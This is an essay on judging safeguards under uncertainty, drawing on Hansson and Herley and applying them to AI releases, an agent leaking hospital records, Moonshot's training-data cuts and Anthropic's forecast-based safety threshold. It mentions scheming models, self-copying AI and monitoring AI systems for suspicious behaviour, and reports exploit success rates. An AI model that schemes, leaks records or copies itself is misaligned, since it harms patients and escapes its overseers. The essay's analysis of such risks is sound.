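### Mere possibility arguments

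In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls an argument a *mere possibility argument* if it draws a conclusion about what to do from the bare fact that something could happen. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of devices on the scale of molecules. Critics feared that people would use it for mind control, and enthusiasts hoped it would clear blocked arteries, but nobody knew whether anyone could build devices that did either. Each side recognized the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

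The argument has a negative and a positive form:

| Negative | Positive |
|---|---|
| A can lead to B. | A can lead to B. |
| B should not happen. | B should happen. |
| Therefore we should not do A. | Therefore we should do A. |

"AI could kill everyone, so stop building it" has the negative form. "AI could cure cancer, so build it faster" has the positive one.

Such arguments are sometimes good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. Hansson thinks the visitor should listen, even though there is no reason to believe that it is loaded. The visitor also loses nothing by putting the pistol down. And the warning has a little more support than Hansson suggests, since everyone knows what a loaded pistol does and that people have shot themselves with guns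 they thought were empty.

Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry a drug to the right organ, because the devices might have toxic effects that doctors would discover only years later. This argument has the same form as the warning about the pistol, but it is much less persuasive because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

The main problem with mere possibility arguments is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of them. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. The possibility of war doesn't help anyone choose between options unless there is some reason to think that one is more likely than the others to lead to it. People who respond only to the possibilities they have heard about let others decide which ones they consider. They may also notice only the possibilities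 that support what they already think. In a later article, *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson adds that this selection is especially likely to be biased when rich or passionate campaigners are active on only one side.

His example of a fear that deserved little attention is polywater, a supposed form of water. In 1969 some people worried that it would turn all the natural water on Earth into polywater and end all life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. Chemists could invent many similar stories, and there was no good reason to take precautions against this one in particular.

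### The tests of alternative effects and alternative causes

Hansson proposes two tests for deciding which possibilities matter. The *test of alternative effects* is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. But they might also use them to spy, and if countries are less likely to go to war when they have reliable intelligence about each other, the robots could prevent a war. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't try to settle this dispute, but he values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

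An equally strong possibility on the other side cancels the original argument but, as Hansson points out in a footnote, doesn't show that we should go ahead.

The *test of alternative causes* is to check whether the effect is just as plausible without the action. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would create a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who don't. But any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever researchers would work on instead. The same test also counts against unsupported hopes. Nanotechnology could provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but so could biotechnology. Without a credible design, this hope is a reason to fund research in general but not nanotechnology in particular.

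In 2011 Hansson made these tests the third step of a longer procedure:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Examine them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A danger is more serious if it is new, has no limits in space or time, or interferes with a complex system.
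5. Imagine looking back on the decision later, and choose a course of action that will still be defensible then.

The order of the steps matters. An AI that could copy itself around the world would count as very serious at the fourth step, but polywater would have too if chemists hadn't dismissed it at the second.

### "A stronger model could help someone build a weapon"

One argument against releasing a stronger AI model is that it could help someone build a weapon. To apply the test of alternative effects, we would look for ways the model could prevent similar harm. It might help researchers develop vaccines, or help programmers repair the flaws that hackers exploit.

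How well these benefits offset the danger depends on the weapon. Attackers and defenders of software look for the same flaws, so a model would plausibly help defenders at least as much as attackers, especially if defenders got it first. A biological weapon could kill many people before anyone had a vaccine, so the benefits would have to be much larger to outweigh the danger. The developer may also have options between full release and no release. Giving the full model only to trusted laboratories, for instance, may keep most of the benefits without the danger.

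The test of alternative causes is whether the person could build the weapon without this model. Withholding the model will achieve little if an equally capable one is already public, but the argument for withholding it is much stronger if it is the first that can guide a beginner through the whole process. Righetti's proposed trial of beginners with and without an AI mentor would measure how much that guidance helps.

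Companies could abuse this test, though. Each could say that withholding its own model is pointless because a competitor will soon release one just as good. If they all reason this way, they will all release their models and make that prediction come true. A government that can restrict every company at once should therefore compare what would happen if they all released such models with what would happen if none did.

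We can apply these tests to the original argument only after someone has specified the weapon, who might build it and what help they already have. By then it is no longer a mere possibility argument. Hansson describes the same change in an argument about smoking. A smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. His friend answers that those dangers are quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers early.

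### Undetected dangers and missing proof

People can also dismiss a danger too easily. Hansson (2004) describes the *ostrich's fallacy*, common in public debates about risk, of treating a danger that nobody has detected as acceptable. Suppose the hospital's agent leaks records in one message in 10,000. Testers who send 300 messages will probably see no leak, but a hospital that receives 1,000 a day should expect one about every ten days.

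Another is the *proof-seeking fallacy*, rejecting any action against a danger because there is no scientific proof of it. Hansson explains, in a passage the climate scientist Judith Curry (2013) reprinted on a blog, that scientists usually consider it worse to report an effect that doesn't exist than to miss one that does, so they put the burden of proof on whoever reports the effect. People who manage risks often have more to fear from missing a real danger. If there are fairly strong signs that a chemical is highly toxic, it would be unwise to wait for complete proof before protecting the workers who handle it.

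These fallacies don't conflict with Hansson's complaint about mere possibilities, because there is already fairly strong evidence that the chemical in his example is toxic. People can reasonably act on such evidence before there is proof, but a mere possibility gives them no evidence to act on.

It can also be reasonable to infer safety from a failure to find danger. Scientists can't rule out with complete certainty that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, could contribute to autism in some child. They also can't rule out with complete certainty that it prevents autism. But Hansson notes that studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people have found no difference in autism rates, and that nobody has presented a plausible way for the vaccine to cause autism. Unlike the hospital with its 300 messages, these researchers looked hard enough to have had a good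 chance of finding a large effect.

### Why safeguards accumulate

Once people adopt a safeguard, they may find it very hard to show that it is unnecessary. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why with simple set theory. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid all bad outcomes, and let X be the set of systems that have a certain safeguard. For the hospital, X could be the agents with a filter that blocks any reply containing a second patient's record number.

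| Claim | In sets | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is enough | X ⊆ Y | A leak from an agent that has the filter |
| The filter is necessary | Y ⊆ X | An agent that lacks the filter and will never leak |

One leak shows that an agent is not in Y. But nobody can observe that an agent is in Y, because it might leak tomorrow. Herley calls a set *untestable* if nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it, and makes three numbered claims:

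1. Observation can verify, but cannot falsify, a claim that an event will occur, unless the claim includes a time limit.
2. No observation can falsify the claim that a condition is necessary for belonging to an untestable set.
3. No observation can falsify the claim that a condition which is sufficient for belonging to an untestable set is also necessary.

The first claim applies Popper's point about existential statements to the future, and the second follows from the definition. To refute "you need this filter", a critic would have to find an agent that is in Y but not in X, but nobody can observe that any agent is in Y.

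The third claim is a special case of the second, but the mistake it describes is very easy to make. A random 40-character password is enough to stop guessing attacks, on reasonable assumptions about the attackers' computers. If someone then says that nothing shorter will do, no observation can prove them wrong. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that doesn't refute the claim.

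As a result, safeguards accumulate, because a new attack, or just an idea for one, can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can justify removing one. Mathematical proofs don't solve this problem, because they rely on assumptions about what an attacker can do. If engineers underestimate the attacker, a successful attack will reveal their mistake, but if they overestimate the attacker, nothing will. An AI developer who assumes that a model is a brilliant schemer has the same problem, because years of good behaviour would not show that the assumption was too pessimistic.

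Herley uses passwords to illustrate how experts who treat one sufficient measure after another as necessary end up requiring something that almost nobody can do. Having a different password for every account is enough to prevent a theft from one website from exposing the others. But someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to memorise about 4,525 random bits. The passwords account for 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits, and the other 525 record which password goes with which account, since there are 100! ways to match them and log₂(100!) ≈ 525. This is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

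Software can remember people's passwords, but the problem isn't limited to passwords. When no safeguard has a testable justification, nobody can rank them, so users and companies with limited time have to guess which ones to skip. In the interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said that experts had taken decades to discover that some of their password advice was wrong. He thought errors were to be expected, but that going so long without feedback was entirely avoidable. He concludes that nobody can tell whether untested safeguards are working, not that they are worthless.

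### "A bad outcome can occur"

People who recommend a safeguard often fall back on the weaker claim that a bad outcome *can* occur without it. Herley considers this a tautology, because it means only that anything the safeguard doesn't make impossible can happen. The same reasoning would justify adding more safeguards, such as a second filter, a third filter and a guard beside the computer.

He is right if "can" means only that nobody has ruled the outcome out. But if the critic finds a message that makes the agent leak only when the filter is off, she has given a real reason for having the filter. She still hasn't shown that the hospital *needs* it, since another safeguard might also stop the leak.

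Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the safeguard should visibly improve outcomes. Simply comparing people who have a safeguard with people who don't may show no benefit, even if the safeguard is valuable. Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on ships without them unless the ship sinks. If an attack succeeds against one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a safeguard against it works.

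A testable claim therefore has the form

Outcome(with the safeguard | conditions) > Outcome(without it | conditions)

where a higher value is better. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. If passengers with lifeboats then survive no more often than passengers without them, the claim is false.

The conditions under which a safeguard is supposed to work have to be definite. If it works only against "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its defenders can always say that the attackers in the test weren't motivated enough. Herley and van Oorschot point out in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that stating what evidence would falsify a claim forces its author to clarify it.

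At the hospital, testers could send 1,000 forwarded email threads, each containing two patients' details, to copies of the agent with and without the filter. The developer might predict at least fifty leaks without the filter and at most five with it. If the two versions leaked equally often, the hospital would have a reason to remove the filter. Anyone who still argued that the filter helps in other conditions would have to specify those conditions.

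### Moonshot's training data

In October 2026 the Chinese AI company Moonshot published an unusually direct test of a safeguard. It was about to release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own computers. To make the model less useful to hackers, Moonshot removed security-related material from its training. The company then compared the model with a version trained with that material (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Each model received the source code and the finished version of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had to use the flaw to run code of its choice.

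The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of these tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81 per cent. Moonshot therefore has good evidence that removing the material made the model worse at this kind of hacking. The comparison could have shown no difference, so it did test the claim. But Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and outsiders can't repeat it without the uncut version.

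The released model failed twice as many tasks, 19 per cent instead of 9.5, but it still solved 81 per cent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent.

The test doesn't show directly whether the cuts prevented any attacks, partly because an attacker could have used a different model. Moonshot found that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An attacker who wanted whichever of these open models was best at hacking would have chosen Kimi, at 90.5 per cent, without the cuts and DeepSeek's model, at 85.7 per cent, with them. For this attacker, the cuts made a difference of 4.8 percentage points rather than 9.5.

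The test of alternative effects raises a different problem, because the safeguard may also hinder defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old code that rarely gets a security review. If so, making the model worse at finding flaws also made it less useful to them. The company hasn't shown whether this harm is larger than the benefit of hindering attackers.

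To measure something closer to the number of attacks prevented, Moonshot could hire people with little hacking experience to try to break into copies of a small company's network. Half would use the released model and half the version without the cuts, and everyone could also use any other public model. If both groups broke in equally often, the cuts would have failed under conditions fairly close to real use. The experiment still wouldn't show how many people would attempt such attacks in the real world.

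### The argument from stakes

Many people think that if a possible harm is bad enough, uncertainty about its probability hardly matters. Hansson quotes the ethicists Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, who argue that we would have to take seriously even a remote possibility that a policy would cause a devastating war. They suggest treating most possibilities for future technology as "reasonable until proven otherwise", since people once thought telephones and aeroplanes were impossible or impractical.

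A simple calculation shows what is right about this. Suppose a safeguard costs C and the harm would be a loss of L. The probability of the loss is p₀ without the safeguard and p₁ with it. The safeguard reduces the expected loss by (p₀ − p₁)L, so it is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁)L > C, or p₀ − p₁ > C/L

Suppose the hospital could pay a clerk £40,000 a year to check the agent's replies, and a serious leak would cost it £2 million. C/L is then 0.02, so the checks are worth paying for if they would cut the yearly chance of a serious leak by more than 2 percentage points. A cut from 5 to 1 per cent would be enough, but a cut from 1 to 0.5 per cent would not.

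When the possible loss is enormous, even a very small reduction in its probability can justify a safeguard. A $1 billion safeguard against a $10 trillion disaster is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the disaster by at least 1 in 10,000. No test record could show whether a disaster that can happen only once has a probability that small. It would therefore be a serious mistake to reject the safeguard just because nobody has observed the danger.

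But a mere possibility doesn't justify the safeguard. "It could happen" is true whether the probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. Removing a 1-in-a-trillion chance of losing $10 trillion is worth $10.

Nor does it help to imagine an even larger loss. A safeguard might itself bring about a disaster, for example by delaying a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. If the safeguard lowers the probability of one disaster by a and raises the probability of another, equally bad one by b, it is worth having only if

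(a − b)L > C

If we know only that both disasters are possible, we don't know whether a is larger than b. And if b is larger, increasing L makes the safeguard look worse. This is a numerical version of the test of alternative effects. Hansson cites a similar example from Michael King and colleagues. A chemist could conceivably create a substance that destroys the ozone layer and with it all life on Earth, but a ban on making new chemicals would also prevent new medicines.

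The calculation assumes that people can measure the cost and the loss in the same units and care only about averages. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid extinction, and some would refuse to put a price on extinction. They would still need some idea of how much a safeguard lowers the probability of extinction, because they can't pay for every safeguard that might help.

Even a small probability of catastrophe can justify a safeguard, so people who disagree about AI can sometimes accept the same one. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics put the probability at 0.12 per cent and the worried group put it at 20 per cent. If a catastrophe would cost at least $10 trillion, even the sceptics should accept a $1 billion safeguard that removed a twelfth of the risk they see, provided it had no serious side effects. With the loss at $10 trillion, a halt to AI development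 that cost $1 trillion would have to lower the probability by 10 percentage points. The worried group could justify the halt if it halved the risk, but the sceptics couldn't justify it even if it removed the whole risk. The two groups can therefore agree on the cheaper safeguard without settling their disagreement about probability, but they would need to settle it before agreeing on the halt.

### When waiting costs more

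A pessimist can reply that these probabilities take time to estimate and that the disaster may come first. Hansson, in Curry's excerpts, supports this reply by describing a *delay fallacy*, the argument that people should not decide yet because they will know more later. The danger may grow while they wait. The same argument can also be made at every stage, so it could postpone a decision forever. Further research may not even reduce the uncertainty, because new results often raise new questions.

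Suppose a one-year study would show whether the danger is real. A company that adopts the safeguard now will waste a year's cost, C, if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If it waits, its expected loss is qL, where q is the probability that the disaster happens during that year and the safeguard would have prevented it, and L is the loss from the disaster. Ignoring what happens after the study, the company should act now if q is greater than C/L. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year and the loss would be $10 trillion, this threshold is again 1 in 10,000.

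The pessimist is therefore right if the danger could plausibly arrive before the evidence does. If the danger is almost certainly decades away and the study takes a year, waiting carries little risk. Curry adds that each of Hansson's fallacies has a converse. Always asking for one more study could prevent any safeguard, but always saying that it may soon be too late could justify any safeguard at any time.

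The calculation also assumes that the company will drop the safeguard if the study finds no danger, but people often keep precautions long after they stop being needed. Hansson gives the example of the lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, which many countries introduced in the early 1980s to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, though a shorter waiting period still helped against very recent infections. When Hansson wrote in 2020, many countries still had the lifetime ban, which reduced the number of donors and gave no extra protection.

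In July 1974, genetic engineers voluntarily postponed certain experiments with modified DNA, and in February 1975 a conference agreed to resume them with safeguards. But more than forty years later, some activists still described genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects.

A precaution that lasts for decades adds up to far more than one year's C. The pessimist's reply is therefore stronger if the safeguard has an expiry date or would end after a specified test result. It is also stronger if going ahead is harder to undo than waiting. For example, a developer can publish an open-weight model a month late, but can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

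### Anthropic acts on a forecast

Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. In November 2026 it went further and declared, based on what it expected to happen, that it had met one of its safety thresholds. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can meet it when AI's abilities improve as much in one year as they previously would have in two. AI's own contribution must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

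Anthropic's policy applies if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" such a doubling. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the document is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

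A good reason to let expectations count is that researchers measure progress by testing finished models, so by the time the tests show an acceleration, the faster research has already happened. Anthropic warned in its original filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. If it waited for clear measurements, it would probably adopt its safeguards too late.

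METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the 2 that the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July, but the figure was close enough that it was reasonable to expect later models to cross it.

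Some of the measures in Anthropic's policy for this stage also cost little compared with the possible harm. The company plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. If the forecast is wrong, it will have spent money on some unnecessary monitoring, but if it had waited and the forecast was right, it might have lost track of research that its own AI systems were carrying out. However, the filing says only that Anthropic is still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold, which doesn't show that the safeguards are in place.

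Outsiders can't properly check the forecast either. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them, because Anthropic redacted information that it said could help competitors. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Without a date, a year of slow progress couldn't show that the forecast was wrong. If Anthropic published even a rough figure and a deadline, outsiders could later judge whether it had acted too early, and the company would know when to consider dropping measures that had proved unnecessary.
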